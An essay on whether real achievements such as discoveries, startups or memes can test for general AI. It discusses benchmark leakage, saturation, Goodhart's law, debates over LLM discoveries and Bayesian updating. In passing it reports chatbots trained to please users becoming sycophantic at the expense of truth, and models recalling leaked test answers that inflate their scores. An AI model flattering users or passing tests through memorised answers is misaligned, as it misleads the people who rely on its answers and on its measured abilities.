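# Scientific breakthroughs, successful startups and persuasive memes as tests of general AI

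## Why some people judge AI by achievements instead of exams

Real-world tests of artificial intelligence (AI) measure whether a system can produce something that people outside the test value, such as a discovery or a profit. The three achievements considered here are a scientific breakthrough, an idea for a startup that makes money, and an idea that spreads because it changes minds. Some people hold that a machine could pass every existing exam and still lack general intelligence, and that only achievements like these would demonstrate it. The question matters in practice because exam scores guide decisions about putting AI systems to use and inform policy and regulation, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out.

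### LLMs, agents, benchmarks and AGI

Most of the systems in the dispute are large language models (LLMs). Developers first train an LLM to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it to follow instructions, using examples of requests carried out well and people's judgments of which answers are better. Modern LLMs rarely work alone. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the LLM as a language interface to a larger system, in which the model hands parts of a problem to specialised programs. People call an LLM an AI agent when it uses such tools over many steps and looks at the result of each step before taking the next.

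A benchmark is an exam for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let researchers compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns a point for each answer that exactly matches the stored one. Few people care about the problems themselves, which stand in for the multi-step reasoning that GSM8K was designed to measure.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. It most commonly means an AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as parity with human intelligence across a wide range of abilities. Under a stricter definition, the AI must match the best human at every task, which no human does. Economic definitions are based on how much of the paid work in an economy the AI could take over. Many apparent disagreements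 about facts come from these differences in definition. In 2023 Microsoft researchers judged that the language model GPT-4 could be considered an early, incomplete AGI, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that current systems are not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen attributes such disagreements to people using one name for different facets of intelligence.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Dhar and colleagues express that breadth as a formula. Let f(t) be a model's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Q be the distribution that gives the chance of each task coming up. The model's generality is then the expected value of f(t) over Q, which is an average weighted by how likely each task is. They add that the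 average can mislead, because one model may fail only at the hardest tasks and another, with the same average, only at trivial ones. Both points matter when judging AI by achievements, because a famous discovery is one task among a great many, and a model can perform brilliantly at it but poorly at nearly everything else.

### Leaks, ceilings and the distance to real work

Critics of benchmarks generally question their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the validity of 445 LLM benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. One of the paper's examples is the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It forbids calculators, so its setters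 choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle larger numbers.

The simplest way for an exam to lose validity is for its questions to leak. Developers train LLMs on much of the public web, which includes many test questions and their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this spoiled a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model must write a code change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's model did so when given only a task's identification code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost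 impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not ask for, and the model, in its written reasoning, recalled the parameter from later versions of the software. OpenAI did not estimate how much leaks had raised the scores, but it judged the problem serious enough to stop reporting them.

Exams also become less useful for comparing top models as scores approach the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close to separate reliably and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). The index is 0.37 when the gap equals the uncertainty and 0.78 when the gap is half the uncertainty. When the index is near 1, the ranking is mostly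 noise. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions private made little difference. Errors in the questions can also lower the highest achievable score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain mistakes.

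The whole cycle can now take less than a year. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. If 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so it is hard to say what a higher score would mean.

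Models that have saturated a sound exam have mastered the task in it, but they may not be able to do the corresponding job. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a test of this by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a human or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had in fact adopted). Some changes were rejected for poor code quality, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each,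 with no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

A more recent test, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields. Professionals did more than 6,000 hours of work on them, worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the AI's product with the professional's. In July 2026, the best agent, running Anthropic's model Fable 5, equalled or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best figure at the benchmark's launch, less than a year earlier, was 2.5%. Progress has been fast from a low base, whereas GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks, is already close to saturation. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the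 tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions.

One entry in the freelance test also illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A client wanted a bathroom redesign with photorealistic pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried out an automated judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.25%. The Center attributes such errors to the judge's inability to operate the software and inspect the files. Nguyen gives a broader example, in which developers who train chatbots to please their users get chatbots that agree with users at the expense of the truth. Goodhart's law applies to real achievements too, because a company that wants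 to announce a breakthrough has reasons to define the word generously.

People who build benchmarks disagree about how far exams are to blame for the gap between AI's scores and its real-world effects. In a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that makes and tracks benchmarks, Tom Adamczewski discussed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. He said that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer them to affect the economy far more than models actually did when they got half of them right. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that people had expected too much of the test, since a high score shows only that a model can answer self-contained science questions of that kind. If Burnham is right, the remedy is to infer less from scores. Adamczewski suspects a harder problem, that long and messy real tasks are difficult to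 capture in any benchmark. On either view, people have to infer from a score whether an AI can do the things they care about, and real achievements appeal as tests because they make that inference unnecessary.

### From Turing's game to discoveries, profits and memes

People were dissatisfied with indirect measures before LLMs existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends heavily on the judge, a weakness that benchmarks with fixed scoring rules avoid. Later proposals require the machine to achieve something, not just seem human in conversation. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, which measures the share of jobs ordinarily done by humans that machines can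 do acceptably. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano set a more ambitious goal in his Nobel Turing Challenge, which calls for an AI that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries, largely on its own, by 2050. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, has proposed a test in which the AI must make money.

A scientific breakthrough, a profitable startup and a successful meme (an idea, phrase or image that spreads as people copy it) can each begin as a short text. A new hypothesis may fit on a page, a business pitch in a few paragraphs and a slogan in a line. LLMs produce text, so the lack of a body does not excuse failure at this stage, though it may well hold an AI back later, when someone has to run the experiment or visit the customers.

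A discovery also has no answer key, because a problem with a known solution leaves nothing to discover. This removes the simplest form of leakage, and there is no maximum score. The judges are instead the scientists who build on a result, the customers who pay for a product, and the people who repeat an idea to others. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a program can often check that a proof is correct, although it cannot settle whether the theorem was worth proving. Epoch AI has used this to build FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark made entirely of unsolved problems that mathematicians would like to see solved. A model that solves one of them has both passed an exam and made a discovery, so exams and achievements are less distinct than the dispute makes them seem.

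### Once, regularly, unaided

News of an AI achievement can support three claims of very different strength: that an AI has done it once, does it regularly, or does it without human help.

A single success is weak evidence that a system succeeds regularly when nobody reports the failures. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of success at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 attempts. A reader who hears only about a success cannot distinguish this system from one that nearly always succeeds.

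Researchers can measure how reliably AI agents complete software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that each agent should complete half the time, and the length it should complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of around that length. It succeeded at every attempt on about a third of them, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and a startup or a research programme takes months or years. Nobody can discover the same thing twice, so evidence that an AI makes discoveries regularly has to come from a series of different problems, with the failures counted.

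The claim that an AI worked unaided is about autonomy, the share of the work that the AI does without human help. That work includes choosing the problem and checking the result as well as solving it. An AI can succeed regularly and still need help. Programmers, for example, now routinely hand coding tasks to agents, but spend more of their own time managing them. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians supply both the problem and the program that checks a proposed solution, so a model that solved one of these problems with no hints would have done only the solving by itself. Burnham, who reviews the submissions, says that coming up with suitable problems is the bottleneck, and that AI systems are not very good at it.

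## The argument that only real achievements prove general intelligence

In the August 2023 podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why LLMs had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" when they had memorised nearly everything that people have written down. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a medical cure in that connection.

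In February 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok reposted Patel's question on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *Dwarkesh's Question*, and added that it had received no good answers. That month the AI researcher Cole Wyeth turned the same complaint into a test. Abram Demski, a fellow researcher, quotes him as saying that there is one "crucial test" LLMs have not passed, because they "have never done anything important". By Wyeth's account, they had proved no theorem that anyone cares about, written nothing that anyone would want to read even a year later, and contributed no new insight to any science.

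In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that LLMs lack the general intelligence that humans have. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he described a more detailed test. In his example, an AI doing an ordinary job, such as writing a program to analyse data, runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. It recognises this instead of making up an answer or misapplying a familiar formula. It works out how to attack the problem and solves new sub-problems as they arise, ideally designing tests to catch its own mistakes. By the end it has built several layers of new theory, each based on the one before, and the program works about as well as a human programmer's would. Wyeth asks whether the result matters to other people, while Ruthenis cares more about whether the AI notices for itself that the theory it needs is missing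 and then develops it.

None of these writers sets out a complete argument, but their remarks fit together into one with four premises:

1. A new achievement cannot come from memory, because the training data did not contain it.
2. No narrow method, meaning one that works only on a particular kind of problem, would reach it.
3. The world's verdict on it is hard to game.
4. A generally intelligent system with an LLM's knowledge would produce such achievements often.

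Under premises 1 to 3, if memory, narrow methods and cheating cannot explain an achievement, general intelligence is the remaining explanation. Premise 4 is the independent claim that a lack of discoveries is evidence against a system's general intelligence. A person can therefore believe that a breakthrough would prove general intelligence and still think that the absence of one is very weak evidence against it.

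### New results and old material

The claim about memory is nearly true by definition. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, describes a hypothetical model that predicts an important new phenomenon, which a laboratory later confirms. If the prediction is new, the model cannot have looked it up.

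Establishing that a model's idea is new can be hard. Demski repeats a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. After searching the internet without success, the chemist asked an LLM, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change of setup that fixed it. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had learned it from somewhere, but a second search, for the specific idea, found nobody discussing it. Demski concludes only that LLMs have had more than zero new insights, and asks whether anyone can confirm the story. Even if someone did, the failed search would not prove much, because developers do not publish their training data and a similar fix could appear in an obscure thesis or in a paper about a different compound.

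A second case came up in the discussion under Demski's post. A system called AI co-scientist gave a team of biologists five hypotheses, one of which matched a result that the team had confirmed but not yet published. This was weaker evidence of independent discovery than it first seemed. A commenter found a report that the team had earlier published a related finding and given it to the system, so the system had a strong clue even if it had never seen the answer.

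Some of what LLMs can do falls between recall and discovery. Demski cites an experiment in which researchers trained an LLM further on only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. Demski suggests that ordinary training may leave LLMs with more facts of this kind, pieced together from scattered evidence, including some that no human has written down. The experiment is artificial, as he says, because people already knew where Paris was, but it makes it plausible that a model could state something new without doing anything that resembles research.

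A test can also rule out memory without requiring a discovery. First Proof, which Anthropic (2026) describes in a roundup of research, consists of problems from current mathematics that some people have solved but not yet shared widely, so the graders know the answers but a model cannot recall them. This weakens the claim that only achievements can prove general intelligence. First Proof concedes, however, that most research does not consist of solving well-specified problems, since the researcher first has to work out what the question is. The AI in Ruthenis's scenario has to do this too, whereas a model taking First Proof is given the questions.

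### Narrow systems that make discoveries

AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into. It transformed the study of proteins and earned its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, plan an experiment or fill in a tax return. If prize-winning science were enough to prove general intelligence, AlphaFold would have it, and nobody thinks it does. RAND attributes AlphaFold's success to the nature of the problem, which was extremely hard but well understood, could be stated as a computation, and came with a large amount of measured data. A sceptic can describe such a system as just a more powerful supercomputer.

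Some new results take no intelligence to produce. The software engineer Sean Goedecke imagines connecting a random number generator to a program that tests whether a number is prime. Given random 100-digit numbers, the pair would find a prime after about 230 attempts on average. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes of that length, so almost certainly nobody would have seen this one before. The result would be new and correct, but it would be silly to credit the generator with mathematical talent. Goedecke thinks that research systems built from an LLM and a verifier (a program that checks the output) are too much like this, and Ruthenis makes a similar complaint about people who pick out a model's good answers by hand.

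The comparison works only where good results are common among random attempts. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and ten moves look possible at each step. There are then 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to search blindly, so a system that finds the proof must be choosing its moves very well. This ability is impressive but may still be narrow. Programs that can only play Go also choose well among an astronomical number of move sequences.

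Defenders of the argument can respond by restricting which achievements count. RAND would treat a new concept as conclusive, meaning an idea that makes people say "I get it now" once someone explains it, and that they can then build on. Its examples are Darwin's natural selection, Einstein's curved spacetime, and August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring. In the discussion under Demski's post, Wyeth gave a similar standard, "conceptual knowledge production", and said that a proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would meet it, provided that nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. If a computer settled an open conjecture by working through millions of cases, in a proof that taught humans nothing, the result would qualify under Wyeth's rule about conjectures but not under RAND's standard, which explicitly excludes black-box computation.

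Restrictions like these depend on a guess about what narrow methods will never do, and people have guessed badly before. Patel told Amodei that in 2018 he would have called a description of 2023's models clearly AGI, but that he no longer thought so after seeing them. A reader raised the same problem with Ruthenis, saying that before LLMs one could have argued that no machine would talk without general intelligence, because the space of possible sentences is so vast. The reader asked why the sudden jump in difficulty should come at research and not at talking. Ruthenis replied that "talking" covers two things. One is stringing words into grammatical sentences, which a simple statistical process can do. The other is exchanging information well enough to make discoveries and keep a civilisation going, which he thought required general intelligence and was beyond LLMs. He could see roughly how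 a machine might string words together without thinking as humans do, but he could see no such route for mathematical research. He also accepted that a working counterexample would refute him. The reader answered that nobody had known the method behind GPT-4 in advance either, so failing to imagine a method is a poor reason to rule one out.

Ruthenis had already said that isolated successes would not count. AIs would have to do this sort of work frequently, with little tailoring by humans, about as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level essay. They could fail in some fields, as long as those fields were easier to list than the ones where they succeeded. An AI that met these conditions would be significant evidence against his view that systems like LLMs are not on the way to AGI, a view he repeated in *A Bear Case* (2025).

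His conditions rule out AlphaFold, since a program that predicts how proteins fold is no use for anything else. They also change the test from a single famous breakthrough to breadth, which is what people usually mean by "general". The difficulty of each feat then matters less than the number of unrelated fields in which the AI can manage one.

### Who decides that it counts

AI-made pictures and music have won awards, but anyone can reply that they lack real creativity, and no further evidence will settle whether they do. RAND presents scientific discovery as a test that avoids this problem, as well as the problem of developers gaming exams. An experiment can show whether a prediction was right, just as a program can check a proof.

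Researchers judge a result by whether it matters as well as whether it is correct. It is fairly easy to produce a correct new result, for instance by linking several well-known facts into a short chain. Producing one that matters is hard, and researchers decide what matters partly by beauty and partly by what is in fashion. The commentary was responding to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had said in April 2025 that top scientists credited the company's models o3 and o4-mini with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". Experts can argue for years about whether an idea is useful, or even novel, and other people have no way to tell who is right.

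Commenters on Demski's post discussed one such claim. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist whose papers have close to 30,000 citations, had reported that OpenAI's model o1-pro produced a new idea in immunotherapy. One commenter noted that Unutmaz was an enthusiast whom OpenAI trusted with early access to its models. Another asked whether the suggestions had worked. Unutmaz was an expert in the relevant field, but his report was still an opinion about a promising idea that no experiment had yet confirmed.

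Ruthenis worried that an AI might satisfy the wording of his test without having the ability it was meant to detect, which he called "reality Goodharting." For example, an AI might apply an existing theory in a different field, and people might describe that as new mathematics. Or engineers might find one unusual research task that one model happens to be able to do. Either could happen without dishonesty, because if enough people look for an example, somebody will find one that fits the wording.

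Waiting gives some protection against this. Wyeth asked whether anyone would want to read an LLM's work in ten years, which publicity can do little to influence, but that test takes ten years. Mathematics allows a quicker test, because mathematicians have often agreed that a problem is important long before anyone solves it, so nobody can inflate its importance afterwards to suit the solver. RAND named pure mathematics as the most likely field for an early success, though in June 2025 it doubted that an indisputable one would come soon. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

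### Should a general intelligence have made discoveries already?

Patel's question has force only if a general intelligence would have made discoveries with what LLMs know. Amodei, answering Patel in 2023, agreed that LLMs had made no big discoveries and attributed this mainly to a lack of skill. He said they made new connections as an ordinary person does, such as when writing a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, but were not yet good enough to combine what they knew into a discovery. He thought they were close to doing so, particularly in biology, where a researcher needs to know a great many facts, whereas in physics one has to think and come up with a formula. He admitted that he couldn't really explain why their enormous advantage in knowledge had not already made up for their lack of skill.

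In 2023 Tabarrok answered with a quip that the models had probably made discoveries and that nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 he thought this less clear, as he wrote on Marginal Revolution. A more serious version of the quip is that an LLM normally computes only when someone sends it a request, and a person who asks whether two facts are connected has already done part of the work by choosing them. Without that choice, a model that knows a million facts would have about 500 billion pairs to consider, nearly all of them worthless. Somebody could pay to run through them, with a second model discarding the dull results, but most of the money would be wasted. A model can therefore know the facts without having compared them, which may explain part of the shortage of discoveries but doesn't settle whether LLMs are intelligent. Nobody can test Patel's comparison directly, because no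 moderately intelligent person has ever memorized that much.

Human beings are the standard example of general intelligence, and most of them never make a breakthrough. A reader made this objection to Ruthenis, saying his scenario felt like a "Can you write a symphony" type of test, since very few people alive could carry it out without help. If the theory concerned something all humans have, the reader argued, then some part of everyday thinking must rely on it, and Ruthenis should be able to name an easier test. The reader also suggested scanning people's brains during each step of the scenario to see how similar the scans were.

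Ruthenis replied that the bar was necessarily high. He was not happy about this, but he put it down to the subject itself. He could point to everyday signs of general intelligence, such as the way people find their way around unfamiliar environments without experience of them. These signs depend on how thinking feels from the inside, though, which makes them hard to verify, and they had not persuaded anyone who was not already inclined to agree. (Another reader could in fact write a symphony, having taken the sort of composition class that requires it, and proposed that an AI should write a fugue unsupervised for a professor to mark.)

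There is a good reason to hold an LLM to a higher standard than a person. When a student answers a hard question, the examiner can infer a lot, because the student has not read every textbook in the library. An LLM may have, so to learn as much about it, the examiner has to ask about something that reading does not cover. For a system that has read nearly everything, little remains except unsolved problems. An AI's success on these problems therefore deserves attention, but failure does not show that it lacks general intelligence, since nearly every human would fail too. A defender of the argument could reply that an AI with so much knowledge and speed should do better than nearly every human, but that demands more than human-level intelligence.

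Four academics, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, made this point part of a larger case in *Nature* in 2026. They argued that AI had already reached AGI by reasonable standards. According to the account by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they look for no single decisive test. They consider a series of increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as people do when judging one another:

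- The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve.

Chen and colleagues judge that the leading LLMs already meet the first two levels. They consider the third unnecessary because AGI does not have to exceed human mental capacity.

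In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, revised after the *Nature* article appeared, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) object that a series of tests is only as valid as the tests in it, and that critics have long disputed whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Adding levels does not help if they measure different things. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) also objects that much of the case for AGI rests on benchmarks, which assess specific capabilities under controlled conditions.

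Subasioglu and Subasioglu regard a second objection as stronger. Psychologists who measure intelligence try to separate what a person knows from the capacity to acquire and use knowledge. No one considers a competent adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about a subject they have never encountered. An AI's score mixes knowledge with capacity. A model may fail because it lacks the capacity or because it never saw the relevant material, and it may pass only because it saw that material. Nobody can correct for this afterwards, because the training data are neither public nor fixed.

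This second objection resembles the complaint about memory that opens the argument for achievements. A discovery partly answers it, because the new result cannot have been in the old material the AI was exposed to. The two authors, however, want to judge an AI by how it is organised, for example by whether it can revise a single structure of knowledge without retraining, and do not recommend discoveries as the remedy. They point out that Chen and colleagues themselves concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models' abilities arose. By the two authors' standard, a breakthrough is just another performance, and AlphaFold partly supports this view.

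Chen and colleagues argue convincingly that AGI does not require breakthroughs. If AGI means roughly the breadth of human ability, it cannot require a feat beyond almost all humans. Their claim that conversation and expert exams are enough is much more open to dispute, because it is subject to all the leakage and validity problems of exams. One can reject that claim and still accept their argument about breakthroughs.

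### How far a breakthrough should change one's mind

The argument fails as a strict proof because AlphaFold made a discovery without being general, and ordinary people have general intelligence even though they don't make discoveries. It works better as an argument about how much a breakthrough should raise someone's confidence that a system is general.

The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is the probability of the result if the system is general, divided by its probability if the system is narrow. To update a belief, one expresses it as odds and multiplies:

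new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain AI is general. Suppose also that a general system would have a 60% chance of producing a breakthrough in a given period, and a narrow one a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a breakthrough would double the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance, and the observer should still think the system is probably narrow.

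Now suppose that the AI succeeds in several unrelated fields, which has a 0.5 chance if the AI is general and a 0.05 chance if it is narrow. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4, and the probability that the AI is general rises from 20% to 71%. A general system has a 0.4 chance of producing no breakthrough and a narrow one a 0.7 chance, so failure would multiply the original odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and lower the probability from 20% to 12.5%.

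| Result | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 33% |
| No breakthrough | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| Success in unrelated fields | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| No such success | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 11.6% |

With these numbers, failing the broad test is about as strong evidence against the AI's general intelligence as failing to produce the single breakthrough, but passing it is much stronger evidence in favor. This is why Ruthenis refuses to count isolated instances.

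The argument's premises can also be read as claims about the two columns of probabilities. Someone who thinks that memory, narrow methods and gaming could hardly ever produce a breakthrough is giving a narrow system a near-zero chance of producing one. If that chance were 0.01, the ratio in the first row would be 60, and one breakthrough would raise belief that the system is general from 20% to 94%. AlphaFold is a reason to choose a much higher number, at least for problems that people can state as a computation. At 0.5, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the same breakthrough would raise belief to 23%. Most of the disagreement over what a breakthrough would prove is about this number, which can differ between kinds of breakthrough. A new concept like natural selection may well warrant a lower number than a new protein structure.

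Patel's expectation that discoveries should come often is a claim about how likely a general system is to produce a breakthrough. If a breakthrough were certain, failure would reduce belief that the system is general to zero. The symphony objection lowers that probability, which makes failure weaker evidence against generality. Failure also becomes stronger evidence the longer it continues. Suppose that after several more years of determined effort, the chance of at least one breakthrough had grown to 0.9 for a general system and 0.4 for a narrow one. Continued failure would then multiply the odds that the system is general by 0.1/0.6, and belief would fall from 20% to 4%. So an observer could reasonably worry more about Patel's question in 2025 than in 2023.

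Multiplying by 2 for every breakthrough, which would take the observer to 67% after three, is correct only if the breakthroughs are independent, meaning that one success by a narrow system doesn't make the next more likely. Breakthroughs in a single field rarely are. Once a narrow method has worked on one protein or one family of equations, people will apply it to similar ones, so the later successes add little evidence. Breakthroughs in distant fields are closer to independent, because a method that exploits some peculiarity of proteins doesn't help with, say, economic history.

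Waiting for a decisive result can mean recognizing progress late. A reader warned Ruthenis that his conditions would make it hard for him to change his mind early, because small successes come before large ones and private successes before public ones. Amodei told Patel about a similar effect. When models learned to add, their accuracy seemed to jump, but the probability they gave to the right answer had been climbing long before, from one in a million to one in a thousand. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have shown no progress during that time.

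Another of Ruthenis's readers preferred to update in small steps. The reader was considering a related question, whether AI can greatly speed up science without developing dangerous goals of its own, and rated the evidence from existing LLMs at 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1. Three independent pieces of evidence at 1.5 to 1 would take the observer in the example from 20% to 46%, further than the single breakthrough did, even though each piece is easy to dismiss on its own.

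## How much of the achievement belongs to the AI

A breakthrough is evidence about an AI only so far as the AI produced it, and a headline saying that AI has solved a famous problem leaves that open. A discovery involves at least six kinds of work, which different people or machines can do:

1. choosing the problem;
2. supplying the background, meaning the earlier results and methods that the solution uses;
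3. generating attempts;
4. picking out the good attempt;
5. checking that it is correct;
6. seeing why it matters.

In the rumour about the chemist, the LLM contributed only the suggested fix. The chemist supplied the question, judged the answer worth trying and tested it. Suggesting the fix may have been the hard part, but a system that can do nothing else will make no discoveries until somebody brings it the right question.

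### Random text and its readers

Ruthenis argues that an AI deserves very little credit when humans choose which of its outputs to keep. He imagines a program that produces purely random text. Trillions of people rerun it a million times a second and publish only the outputs that happen to be papers containing important proofs. They will eventually publish new mathematics, but the credit belongs to them, because they did all the work that required understanding. Ruthenis thinks that discoveries made by people directing an LLM are broadly similar. An LLM is far more likely than chance to write something useful, so people need fewer tries, but in his view the decisive contribution still comes from whoever chooses the question and decides which answer to keep.

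The LLM's share of the credit depends heavily on how many fewer tries it needs than a random search. In the earlier example of a 50-step proof with ten possible moves at each step, suppose only one of the 10⁵⁰ sequences works. If an LLM finds it once in 10,000 attempts, the reader who picks it out has narrowed the search by a factor of 10⁴, and the LLM has narrowed it by the remaining factor of 10⁴⁶. By this measure the LLM did nearly all of the searching, but the measure ignores understanding. Recognising an important proof among 10,000 papers takes a lot of mathematical knowledge, and the LLM that wrote them may be unable to do it.

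Automatic proof checking removes the need for such a reader. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step, so picking out the correct proofs takes no human insight. If an LLM connected to Lean proves a hard theorem, the credit can't go to the selector, which is a program that would have kept rejecting random text forever. The other half of Ruthenis's complaint still applies, because a person usually chooses the theorem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people also have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended to prove.

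Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, and a checker that makes even a few mistakes can be nearly useless when successes are rare. Suppose a system makes 100,000 attempts and succeeds once in 10,000, producing about 10 true solutions and 99,990 failures. A checker that wrongly passes 1% of the failures adds about 1,000 false solutions, and somebody has to find the 10 true ones among the 1,010. For true solutions to outnumber false ones, the checker must wrongly pass fewer than about one failure in 10,000. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was far from this standard. If the human evaluators were right, it passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures.

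### Results from a few lines of prompting

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes several announcements in which the people who prompted the AI seem to have contributed no expertise. Google DeepMind wrote that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving algorithms, could work on large classes of problems without extensive expert supervision for each new one. Anthropic's engineers gave its model Mythos Preview a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw in a program. Some engineers with no formal security training left it running overnight and found a working attack in the morning. The company Hiverge set a speed record for training an image classifier and declared that “domain expertise is no longer a prerequisite for breakthrough results.”

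According to the note, a generic prompt can hide expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. Hiverge, for example, set its record in a public competition to reach 94% accuracy on a standard set of images as quickly as possible on one specified chip. The organisers had already found a problem worth solving, and entries could be judged by timing them. The engineers who used Mythos Preview had a similar advantage, because they could test whether an attack worked. DeepMind's wording also allows for a great deal of expertise in building the system before it is applied to any particular problem.

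Another quoted case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function takes the value zero. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to “take a real stab” at it. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis puts all of them, up from the previous best of 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis itself.

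Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are other instances of the model that each do part of the job. His later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". They contained no mathematics, but they had some value, because after 650 failures somebody had to decide that the problem deserved more computing time.

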